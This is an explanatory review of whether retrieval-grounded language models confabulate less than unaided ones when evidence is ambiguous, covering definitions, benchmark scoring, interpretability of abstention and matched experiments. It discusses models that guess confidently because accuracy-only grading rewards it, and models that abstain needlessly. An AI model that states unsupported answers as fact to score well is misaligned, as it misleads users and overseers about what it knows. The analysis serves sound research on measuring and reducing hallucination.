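# Do retrieval-grounded AI systems confabulate less than unaided language models when the evidence is ambiguous?

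## What is being compared, and what counts as ambiguous evidence

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. The models write fluently even when they have no grounds for what they write, so some of their answers contain definite but unsupported statements. Most researchers call these statements hallucinations. Some prefer confabulation, a medical word for the false accounts that certain patients give to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. The standard remedy is to give the model documents, database records or web pages before it answers. A model with this help is called retrieval-grounded, and one without it is called unaided.

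Much of the evidence for retrieval as a remedy comes from questions with one clear answer, but plenty of real questions have no single clear answer. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has two correct answers, Atlanta for the American state and Tbilisi for the country in the Caucasus, and the wording doesn't show which is meant. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) use it as a standard example of an ambiguous query in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*. When they asked a language model for every plausible answer, they collected ten statements, five for each city. Ordinary users, however, just ask the question and get one reply.

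When asked for the capital of Georgia, an unaided model answers well if it gives both Tbilisi and Atlanta and matches each to its Georgia, or if it asks which Georgia the user means. It answers badly if it says only "Atlanta", with no sign that it has picked one reading for the user. If the same model first runs a web search, at best it finds a page on each place and gives both capitals with a source for each. But the search may return only pages on the American state, and then the model again says only "Atlanta", this time with a link that makes the answer look checked. The search may also return pages on both places, which the model then mixes up, as in "The capital of Georgia, a country in the Caucasus, is Atlanta." No source supports that whole sentence, although each half has one, and the extra material made the mistake easier to make.

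### From memory to search

An unaided model answers from parametric memory, the information stored in its billions of numerical weights, or parameters. Training adjusts these weights until the model predicts text well, and in the process they come to encode a good deal of factual information. Users cannot trace a fact in this memory to its source, and the memory holds nothing later than the training data. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis and Perez (2020) paired parametric memory with a second, external memory, an index of Wikipedia that a trained search component could consult. The method is still known as retrieval-augmented generation, usually shortened to RAG. The combined model wrote more specific and more factual text than a strong model with parametric memory alone.

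Later systems follow the same plan with more stages. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a system to resemble those that companies run. Before a user asks anything, software splits the documents into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also converts the user's question into an embedding, and the search step returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. A second model, the reranker, compares these passages with the question and puts the most relevant first. The language model receives the question and the top few passages, then writes the answer.

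The model works from a selection of the evidence, and any of these stages can spoil that selection. In Leung and colleagues' tests, one question asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The search step missed the passage with the answer because the Philippines appeared there only as "the country". Another question asked which of two defendants had received the longer sentence. The search found both sentences, H. Price's eight years and G. Torres's four, but the reranker placed the passage with Price's too low, so the language model received only Torres's. Its answer included a remark that Price's sentence was missing from the material, but still named Torres as the one with the longer sentence.

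Early RAG systems typically search once for each question, according to *ITER* (2026), a paper on search tools for AI agents. A search agent searches in a loop. In the version that *CORE* (2026) describes, the model writes one or more sub-queries, receives short extracts from the matching passages, and then either answers or searches again. The model's output, guided by its instructions, determines the number of rounds. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a search tool and hard factual questions, and the models averaged between three and five searches per question. In *Deep Research*, a survey of such systems, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) list the ability to correct course as one difference between agents and ordinary RAG. An agent whose first search returns only pages about Atlanta can search again for the country, but results that all agree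 may not prompt it to do so.

### Confabulation and its neighbours

A confabulation is a definite claim, stated as fact, that neither the evidence at hand nor reliable knowledge supports. The evidence at hand is whatever the system has retrieved. Reliable knowledge is what any good reference work would settle, so an unaided model that names Paris as the capital of France is not confabulating, even though it has no document to cite. One of Leung and colleagues' questions asked on which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades. The retrieved documents did not contain the answer, but the system picked up a mention of New York in some irrelevant passages and stated as fact that the answer was "The New York Stock Exchange".

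Other errors can look like confabulation. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published an article on his personal website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, citing a contest in South Dakota. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the story within 24 hours. The claim was false, but the systems reported their source correctly. They misjudged the source by accepting one personal website as enough evidence.

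An answer can also be true but incomplete. In Leung and colleagues' tests, the system was asked for the sentences of two defendants, M. Cooper and Y. Nelson, and gave only Cooper's, which was four years. The omission may serve a reader badly, but the system made nothing up. In the Torres answer, by contrast, the system drew a comparison that needed the missing number.

Reasoning errors are harder to separate from confabulation. Leung and colleagues asked which of two companies had reduced its liabilities more. The system named the right company but put the reduction at $50 million instead of $30 million because it wrongly added two numbers from the retrieved text. Nothing supports the $50 million figure, so a strict grader might call it a confabulation. But the evidence did determine the answer, and the model miscalculated it, which is a reason to classify the error separately. *HALLUHARD*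 (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) also excludes reasoning errors from hallucination, along with failed retrieval and stale training data, because these reflect different abilities. The distinction matters in practice because better screening of sources would have prevented the hot dog story but not the Retail Emporium error.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" in a narrower sense, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that controls the randomness in a model's output. For example, given identical instructions, a model sometimes correctly names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as the mutant protein KRAS G12C, and sometimes names a different mutant, G12D. Asking the same question repeatedly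 can expose such errors. The definition excludes errors that a model makes every time because its training data contained a common misconception.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, to mean a confident error that persists through every rewording of the question and every change of sampling settings. If some rewording or change of settings produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, a category that would include the sotorasib error. Defining confabulation by lack of support covers both stable and unstable errors, but is less informative about their cause.

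Published hallucination rates may not separate confident errors from those expressed with uncertainty. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said hallucination should be kept apart from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

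### Six ways for a question to be unsettled

A question is unsettled when the available evidence does not determine a single answer. What a good answer looks like depends on why the question is unsettled, but it often involves abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention broadly to include saying "I don't know", giving a caveat, or answering part of the question and leaving the rest open.

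| What leaves it unsettled | Example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question is underspecified | Kirichenko and colleagues imagine a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kg, without giving the dog's weight | Asks for the weight, or explains how to work out the dose from it |
| Several things share one name | "What does Billy Preston play?", from Lee and colleagues | Piano for the musician, basketball for the athlete, or a question about which is meant |
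| The evidence is insufficient | Leung and colleagues ask how much a company raised in December 2018, and the retrieved text does not mention fundraising | Says that the documents do not cover it |
| Sources disagree | Two histories give different years for the founding of Tbilisi | Gives both years with their sources, and any reason to prefer one |
| The premise is false | "When did Georgia move its capital from Tbilisi to Atlanta?" | Explains that these are the capitals of two different places |
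| Nobody knows the answer | How many people lived in Tbilisi on the day of its founding? | Says that no record exists, and labels any estimate as an estimate |

In the fundraising case, the system had text about 2018 that did not mention fundraising. It treated the omission as evidence that the company had raised nothing that month, and gave that as its answer.

The first two rows overlap but differ in how easy the problem is to spot. Lee and colleagues separate visibly incomplete queries, such as "who sings this", from well-formed ones that look ambiguous only to someone with the right background knowledge. The question "What does Billy Preston play?" gives no sign that two men share the name. A model can detect that the question needs clarifying only if it has learned about both men or finds information on both through retrieval. This is one way search might help with ambiguity, provided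 it returns pages on both men.

Researchers disagree on which questions are ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) counts questions that leave open the time ("Who was the president?"), the version (three films of *Annie* have three different actresses) or the scope ("Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could call for a continent, a front or a single battle). Lee and colleagues apply a stricter test and call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. "Where is the Colosseum?" is unambiguous by this test because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct, so a system can answer without asking for clarification. Using this test, they relabelled as unambiguous 206 questions that were marked ambiguous in AmbigNQ, an older, widely used dataset. Under the new labels, a system that answers those questions directly passes instead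 of failing.

More searching helps with only some of the cases in the table. It doesn't help when no document contains the answer, as with the weight of the user's dog, or when the answer is unknown. It can help when the evidence is insufficient, because that depends on what a particular system retrieved, and a system with a better index may be able to settle the same question. The collection did contain a good answer to the question about Price and Torres, for example. When sources disagree, further searching may settle the question or may only add sources to both sides.

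### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the sources supplied, whether or not they are right, and factually accurate if it agrees with the world. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text says that Google was founded in 2001, but the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text. Answering 2001 would have been faithful but wrong. The best reply gives the document's date and adds that it appears to be mistaken, though a grader looking for a single year may not give it credit.

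*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does not count an answer as a hallucination if it is false only because the model's training data is out of date. For example, a model with training data up to September 2023 might say that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics, which matches what it learned but has been false since the Paris Games of 2024. The paper does count a true answer as a hallucination if it contradicts the document supplied to the model, such as "Paris" when the document says the 2024 Games were held on Mars.

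Systems can rank differently depending on whether a study scores how well they keep to a supplied document or how accurately they answer from memory. In Cheng and colleagues' results, OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on keeping to a supplied document and 57.1% on factual questions from memory, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and 30.6%. On the questions with web search, the two were almost level, at 74.8% and 73.2%. Newer models have replaced both, so the exact scores matter less than the reversal. Subtracting the memory score from the search score doesn't measure the benefit of retrieval, because the two sets contain different questions. Cheng and colleagues dropped from the memory set every question that any of five openly available models could answer, and from the search set every question that one of Google's models could answer without searching.

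Neither faithfulness nor accuracy works well for comparing unaided and retrieval-grounded systems. An unaided model has no supplied sources, so it can't be scored for faithfulness. Accuracy can be scored for both, but only against a correct answer, and an unsettled question has no single correct answer. For example, a system asked for the capital of Georgia might answer "Atlanta" without qualification. A faithfulness grader would pass the answer if the retrieved page is about the US state. An accuracy grader would pass it if the answer key lists Atlanta and fail it if the key lists Tbilisi. A grader who wants the ambiguity pointed out would fail it either way. The answer is not clearly a confabulation, since Atlanta is the capital of one Georgia. But the assumption about which Georgia the user meant is unsupported, and a test has to specify in advance whether an unstated assumption like this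 counts as confabulation.

Standard benchmarks leave such questions out. Cheng and colleagues kept a search question only if three human raters all judged its answer to be correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. For the memory set, their annotators were told to mark an answer as inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it or the topic was in dispute, and the question then had to be corrected or dropped. High scores on these sets therefore don't show how the same systems handle Georgia.

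## Theory: why models guess, and how retrieved text changes the odds

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes guessing to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and to the way benchmarks award points. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", and developers choose training methods partly by benchmark scores, which encourages later models to guess. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Retrieval can supply some of the facts that a model failed to learn in pretraining, but it doesn't change how benchmarks score answers.

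### Errors from pretraining

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only on true text can still write false text. They relate generating valid statements to classifying statements as valid or not, and show that a model that classifies poorly must also generate errors.

The proof starts with a finite set of plausible statements, some valid (V) and the rest errors (E). Half of the classification test consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text. The other half consists of errors, drawn at random with equal chances. A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can serve as the classifier. It accepts a statement if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem then gives a lower limit:

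error rate in generation ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of two is easiest to see when the classifier accepts an error, which happens only if the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. In the test, the same error appears with probability 1/(2|E|), because errors make up half of the test and are all equally likely. The error therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the classification error rate.

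The classifier can also reject a valid statement because the model gave it too low a probability, 1/|E| or less. A well-calibrated model gives the statements at or below that threshold about the same total probability as they have in the training text. Too few of them are valid to account for that total at 1/|E| or less each, so false statements must make up the rest.

The two subtracted terms are usually small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is close to zero even if "I don't know" also counts as valid. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, whenever the two shares differ, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would fit the training text better.

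The misclassification rate depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but birthdays do not. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, minus some small corrections. Alan Turing used the same share to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed, because if many items turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in a set of one billion training examples and the model is perfectly calibrated, the theorem's corrections come to about one percentage point, which leaves an error rate of at least 19%.

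Country capitals appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect errors about Georgia's capital, since both possible answers are common knowledge. It also doesn't explain some factual errors, such as the references to books and articles that models often invent, even though real titles usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are a poor way to store a list of titles.

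These limits apply to a model that has only been pretrained. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would also be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it would not imitate the training text. Later training stages could in principle move a language model toward this behavior.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

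Under the usual grading, a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining however small p is. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an abstention may score lower than an answer with factual errors.

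The effect shows up in results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on it. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. An accuracy leaderboard would rank o4-mini higher, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

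The proposed remedy is to tell the model a confidence threshold t along with the question. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A guess that is right with probability p then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 points, and 0.9 means 9 points. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but the formula and the *Nature* version both give 3.) A threshold of zero brings back ordinary grading. If SimpleQA took off one point per error, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2. Both would do better to abstain every time, but the order of the two models is reversed.

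Examiners and some hallucination researchers have long used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty and that mainstream benchmarks should adopt it. They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. With no scoring rule in the question, the check lowered Gemini's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question stated a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty, the check raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models' scores moved in the same directions. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they answered too often even when told the penalty.

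### Objections to the account

The experiment changed the models' instructions and the scoring, but not their training. It shows that accuracy scores make a useful check look harmful, which gives developers a reason not to adopt the check. Measuring how much of today's guessing comes from past grading would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

Kalai and colleagues raise another difficulty themselves. Users seldom state a confidence threshold, so a model could adjust well to stated penalties and still guess when nobody mentions one. They reply that the right penalty depends on the user and the task, so developers would struggle to agree on an unstated one. A stated rule at least makes it possible to test whether a model can adjust.

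A model that can search has less need to guess, but according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions can't be answered with any amount of search or reasoning. The argument about grading also applies regardless of where a model gets its information. Kalai and colleagues point out that a retrieval-grounded system that earns points only for right answers still gains by guessing when its search fails.

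Ambiguity is harder for the theory to handle. Kalai and colleagues define an error by the question and the response alone. They give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Whether that answer is wrong depends on something the user left out, so their definition doesn't cover this kind of error. They suggest extending the model with a hidden context that is available to graders but not to the language model.

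Even with that extension, grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" would work poorly for such questions. Suppose 60% of the people who ask for the capital of Georgia mean the American state. With a threshold of 0.5, answering only "Atlanta" scores better on average than abstaining, although a reply that gives both capitals would serve everyone. The threshold rule works well for missing evidence and unknowable facts, but for underspecified questions and shared names it also needs a way to credit answers that cover several readings.

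### When retrieval lowers the rate of wrong answers

The effect of retrieval depends on how often the search succeeds and on what the model does when it fails. Let s be the share of questions for which the system retrieves sufficient context, meaning enough for a definite answer. Let a be the wrong-answer rate on those questions and b the rate on the remaining ones. Let c be the rate for the same model unaided. Each rate is a share of all questions in its group, so an abstention lowers the rate without counting as a right answer. The retrieval-grounded system's overall rate is sa + (1 − s)b, and retrieval helps if

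sa + (1 − s)b < c

When a is smaller than b, this is the same as s > (b − c)/(b − a).

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 0.10, b = 0.45 and c = 0.35. Retrieval then helps if s is greater than 0.10/0.35, or about 0.29. If the search finds sufficient context for 80% of questions, the wrong-answer rate falls to 17%, about half the unaided rate. If it finds sufficient context for only 20%, the rate rises to 38%. The break-even point exists only because b is higher than c, which means that insufficient text is worse than no text. If b were no higher than c, and a were lower than c, retrieval would help whatever the value of s.

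Unsettled questions are those with a low s. In the next example, the search succeeds for 90% of settled questions and 10% of unsettled ones, and the unaided rate is 35% for both.

| Questions | Number | Wrong answers, unaided | Wrong answers, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 9,000 | 3,150 | 1,215 |
| Unsettled | 1,000 | 350 | 415 |
| All | 10,000 | 3,500 | 1,630 |

Retrieval cuts the total number of wrong answers by more than half but raises the number on unsettled questions by almost a fifth. A study that reported only the totals in the bottom row would show a large benefit but not this increase.

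Comparing b with c can also mislead because c is the unaided model's average over all the questions, and those for which the search fails may be harder from the start, for instance because they concern obscure people. Suppose the search succeeds for 80% of questions, and the unaided model is wrong on 35% of all questions but 50% of those for which the search fails. It must then be wrong on about 31% of the questions for which the search succeeds. A b of 45% would be higher than c, but still an improvement on the unaided model's 50% on the same questions. To show that insufficient text does harm, a study has to run the unaided model on the questions for which the search failed.

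The value of s also depends on how raters define sufficient context. For the question about the dog's dose, s is plainly zero. For the founding date of Tbilisi, a rater who sees only one of the two conflicting histories may call it sufficient, because each gives a definite year. The same can happen with a page about the American Georgia. A study that rates passages this way would put such questions in the sufficient group and count any errors on them towards a.

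When s is zero, the condition reduces to b < c. Some questions have no correct definite answer, such as how many people lived in Tbilisi on the day of its founding. Any definite figure is unsupported, so b and c measure how often the model gives one. Retrieval does harm here if the retrieved text makes the model more likely to give a figure.

The threshold rule shows how that could happen. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and, without retrieved text, the model correctly estimates its chance of being right at 0.3. It abstains and scores zero. A passage on the right topic that lacks the answer might raise the estimate to 0.6 while the true chance stays at 0.3. The model would then answer and lose 0.4 points on average. Experiments can test whether passages have this effect, and some of the relevant ones look at what happens inside the model.

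### How models decide whether to answer

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes between reading a question and writing a reply. They look for directions, which are patterns in those numbers that go with some property of the text, such as the presence of a famous name. They can then strengthen or weaken a direction while the model runs, which is called steering. If this changes the reply, the direction helps cause the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

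Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in Google's Gemma 2 models that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. One direction responded to "Michael Jordan", and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". They then asked the smallest model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made it decline to answer almost every time, and removing that direction from its weights made it decline far less often. When they strengthened the "known" direction, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1.

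Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A pathway that makes the model decline to answer is active by default, and a well-known name such as Michael Jordan suppresses it. For the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, the pathway stays active and the model declines. When the researchers turned on the features for a known answer, the model consistently replied that Batkin plays chess. The model can also make up an answer without this intervention, when it recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

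A mechanism that responds to familiar names would not by itself protect against ambiguity, because a name like Georgia is both familiar and ambiguous. If anything, a familiar name should make a direct answer more likely. This is an inference from the two studies, since neither tested ambiguous names.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) studied ambiguity in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. They wrote pairs of questions that differ in one detail, such as "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" and the same question about "the 2006 film". Other pairs swapped a real entity for a fictional one, or a harmless request for a harmful one. From 64 pairs of each kind, they computed a direction for each reason to abstain, then used these directions to steer Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In the middle layers, strengthening the direction for ambiguity made the model abstain more often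 on ambiguous questions, and weakening it made the model abstain less often. Steering for one reason also changed abstention for the others, so the three directions share a component. This suggests that, at least in a small model, a general tendency to abstain exists alongside more specific signals.

A model may carry a signal that a question is unanswerable, but the signal may be too weak to stop it from answering. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten open models just before they produced the first word of a reply. They subtracted each model's score for the most likely word that begins an abstention from its score for the most likely word that begins an answer. The difference predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. It tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models carried information about answerability.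 But on average, it favoured an answer for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues traced this to the order in which parts of the model act. Parts that push towards an answer are more common in the earlier layers, while those that push towards abstention mostly come late. Moderately strengthening the late parts cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even extreme strengthening did not eliminate unsupported answers. A small separate classifier that used the same internal signals made more correct decisions overall and cut needless abstentions to 12.7%. The models evidently had more information about whether a question was answerable than their replies reflected.

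This differs from Anthropic's account of Claude, in which abstention is the default and recognition overrides it. In the ten open models, the push to answer builds up first, and a late correction is often too weak to overcome it. The studies used different models, prompts and methods, so each account may be right for the models it covers. In both accounts, the decision to answer or abstain results from competing signals, and anything that strengthens the push to answer can lead to an unsupported reply.

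### Whether retrieved text suppresses abstention

Retrieved text also competes with knowledge the model stored in training. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied answers in which Llama 2, an early open model from Meta, departed from accurate and relevant passages. Of the 1,024 attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, 1,006 used the passages less in the unsupported answers than in sound ones. Feed-forward layers hold much of the knowledge from training, and the later ones added more of it to the unsupported answers. The heads had usually found the right information, but the model lost it while writing. Altering these components had a larger effect than altering others, which supports a causal role.

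The opposite failure, in which bad text overrides the model, seems to depend on attention. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compares five pairs of models matched in size and training data, with only one model in each pair using attention. The models without attention adopted misleading text less often, but were just as prone to errors when they answered from memory. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) uses steering experiments to show that a misleading retrieved detail itself pushes the model towards a wrong answer, and that surrounding text can strengthen this effect by making the detail look usable. The stray "New York" behind the Retail Emporium answer might have acted in this way, though nobody has traced that error inside the system that made it.

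No study found so far, including these, shows inside a model that retrieved text suppresses abstention. The idea is an inference from behaviour, mainly from measured falls in abstention when models receive text. Ferrando and colleagues, Anthropic, and Itai and colleagues used questions without retrieved passages. Sun and colleagues used only accurate, relevant passages, so their results concern wrong use of good evidence. Nguyen and colleagues came closest, because two of their three question sets include passages that lack the answer, but their main analysis does not compare the same question with and without its passage.

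Behaviour alone can be hard to interpret, because models decline to answer in more than one way. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions, models without retrieval denied the question's premise in 32.4% of their replies to unanswerable questions. After a single search, the figure was 13.8%. With retrieval, most of the model families declined mainly by saying that they did not know, so the drop does not by itself mean that they gave more unsupported answers.

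A direct test could use the measure from Nguyen and colleagues. Researchers would ask a model the same unanswerable question alone, with a passage on the topic that lacks the answer, and with an unrelated passage of the same length. If only the passage on the topic shifted the balance towards an answer, and reversing its effect on the relevant components made the model abstain again, there would be direct evidence for a mechanism that has so far only been inferred.

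## Experiments on questions the evidence cannot settle

To find out whether retrieval leads to more unsupported answers, researchers need to ask the same questions with and without retrieved text and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. A fall in abstention doesn't prove harm, because a model that declined to answer without retrieved text may answer correctly with it. Two studies come close to this design. A team at Google used questions with known answers but sometimes gave the model text that didn't contain those answers. A team at Apple and Duke University used questions that no system should answer directly, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?"

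### Text that lacks the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied models released in 2024. It defines retrieved text as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from it. A rater judges this from the question and the text, without an answer key, so even text with a wrong answer can be sufficient. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

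When a question is ambiguous, the text is sufficient only if it clears up the ambiguity and answers the clarified question. For example, if the question is what sport Mia plays, a text that describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball is sufficient, because it has an answer whichever Mia the user means. When the text itself is ambiguous, it has to contain some way to choose between its readings. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to tell which country Ali lives in, since Texas also has a Paris. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

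By the standard of the Mia example, pages on both Georgias are sufficient for the question about the capital, but a rater might also judge a page on the American state alone sufficient.

For most questions, a language model did the rating. It was instructed to consider assumptions implicit in the question, but it wasn't given the rules about ambiguity. To check its ratings, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand. They made the pairs difficult, often by using text that names the right person or place but lacks the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its instructions, matched the human labels on 107 of the pairs (93%). Checking only whether the text contained the expected answer matched them on 81%. The 93% covers all the pairs together, so the model could have done worse on ambiguous ones.

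The main experiments used three sets of questions. FreshQA covers facts that change over time, while MuSiQue and HotpotQA include questions that require combining several facts. The researchers left out FreshQA's false-premise questions and used only the answerable part of MuSiQue, so the experiments mostly test missing evidence. The rater labeled the text sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions, but for only about 44% of the questions in each of the other sets.

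### Where the lost abstentions went

All three large models abstained less when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text may raise a model's confidence. That could be true of Claude and Gemini, but GPT-4o hardly changed. Gemini's 100% is also a poor baseline, because a model that declines every question isn't distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't. Some of the decrease was desirable, since the text often contained the answer and overall performance improved.

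The study gives a full numerical breakdown for two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each table cell shows the percentage without retrieved text, then the percentage with it.

| Model and questions | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MuSiQue | 76.4 → 53.6 | 2.8 → 19.6 | 20.8 → 26.8 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 57.0 → 40.4 | 18.8 → 36.8 | 24.2 → 22.8 |
| Mistral, MuSiQue | 29.8 → 11.8 | 6.6 → 28.8 | 63.6 → 59.4 |
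| Mistral, HotpotQA | 7.6 → 9.2 | 32.0 → 46.6 | 60.4 → 44.2 |

Abstention fell in three of the four cases, but wrong answers rose in only one. That was Llama on MuSiQue, where abstention fell by 22.8 points, right answers rose by 16.8 and wrong answers rose by 6.0. In the other two cases where abstention fell, right answers rose by more than abstention dropped.

These totals could still hide harm where the text was insufficient. Joren and colleagues report results separately for sufficient and insufficient text in their 115 hand-labelled pairs. When the text was insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a wrong answer 40.4% of the time, Claude 36.5% and GPT-4o 15.4%. When it was sufficient, the rates were 14.3%, 3.2% and 12.7%. All three models were wrong more often with insufficient text, but this comparison doesn't include an unaided run, so we can't tell from it whether they would have done better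 with no text.

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), summarizing their team's research in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Google's open model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when given no text and 66.1% when given text with too little information to answer them. The higher figure seems to cover only the questions for which retrieval did not find enough information, and those may have been harder from the start.

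If both figures come from the same dataset, the difficulty of the questions alone can't explain a gap this large. On MuSiQue, the retrieved text was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. If all of Gemma's unaided errors had been on those questions, its unaided error rate on them would have been 10.2/55.4, or about 18%. The result is similar for HotpotQA. On FreshQA, where the text was insufficient for only 22.6% of the questions, the same calculation gives 45%. That is still well below the 66.1% error rate with insufficient text, so insufficient text must have made Gemma answer wrongly more often than no text did. Retrieval can raise the overall rate of wrong answers when this happens.

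According to Joren and colleagues, the large models still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the text was insufficient. The answer often came from their training, and sometimes the text supplied one missing step. Other correct answers were lucky guesses. One question asks for the spouse of a cast member of *King of the Mountain*, without saying which cast member. A model that picks one is marked correct if its choice matches the answer key, even though its assumption is no better supported than the one behind answering only "Atlanta".

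Counting errors by cause can also hide failures to abstain. When Leung and colleagues ran an automatic classifier on 832 errors from their system, it labelled only six as abstention failures. But the classifier matched human labels only 40.3% of the time, and its other categories include cases where the system should have abstained. In one, the documents did not give the total liabilities of a company called Artistic Creations, but the system added and subtracted other sums to reach $85 million. Leung and colleagues use this case to illustrate overreliance on parametric memory, though the system should have said that the documents don't give the total.

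### Matched questions with and without search

Cyrus Rashtchian, a Google researcher, told VentureBeat that companies should test their models both with and without retrieval, and that a model should notice when a question is underspecified instead of copying an answer from the text. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test.

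Their question set, OverSearchQA, has 594 questions that call for abstention and 594 answerable ones of similar wording and length. The unanswerable questions fall into three categories taken from Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench. Of these questions, 256 are underspecified, 192 have a false premise and 146 have no known answer. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is underspecified, and its answerable counterpart is "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?" The researchers removed questions that had become answerable since their source datasets appeared, such as one about the death of a television character who was still alive when the question was written.

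Nine models answered the questions with and without a search tool, which they could use up to ten times or not at all. Each search returned three passages of about 100 words from an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini graded the replies. For the unanswerable questions, it used AbstentionBench's broad definition of abstention, which includes replies that cover several readings of an underspecified question, such as "Atlanta or Tbilisi, depending on which Georgia you mean."

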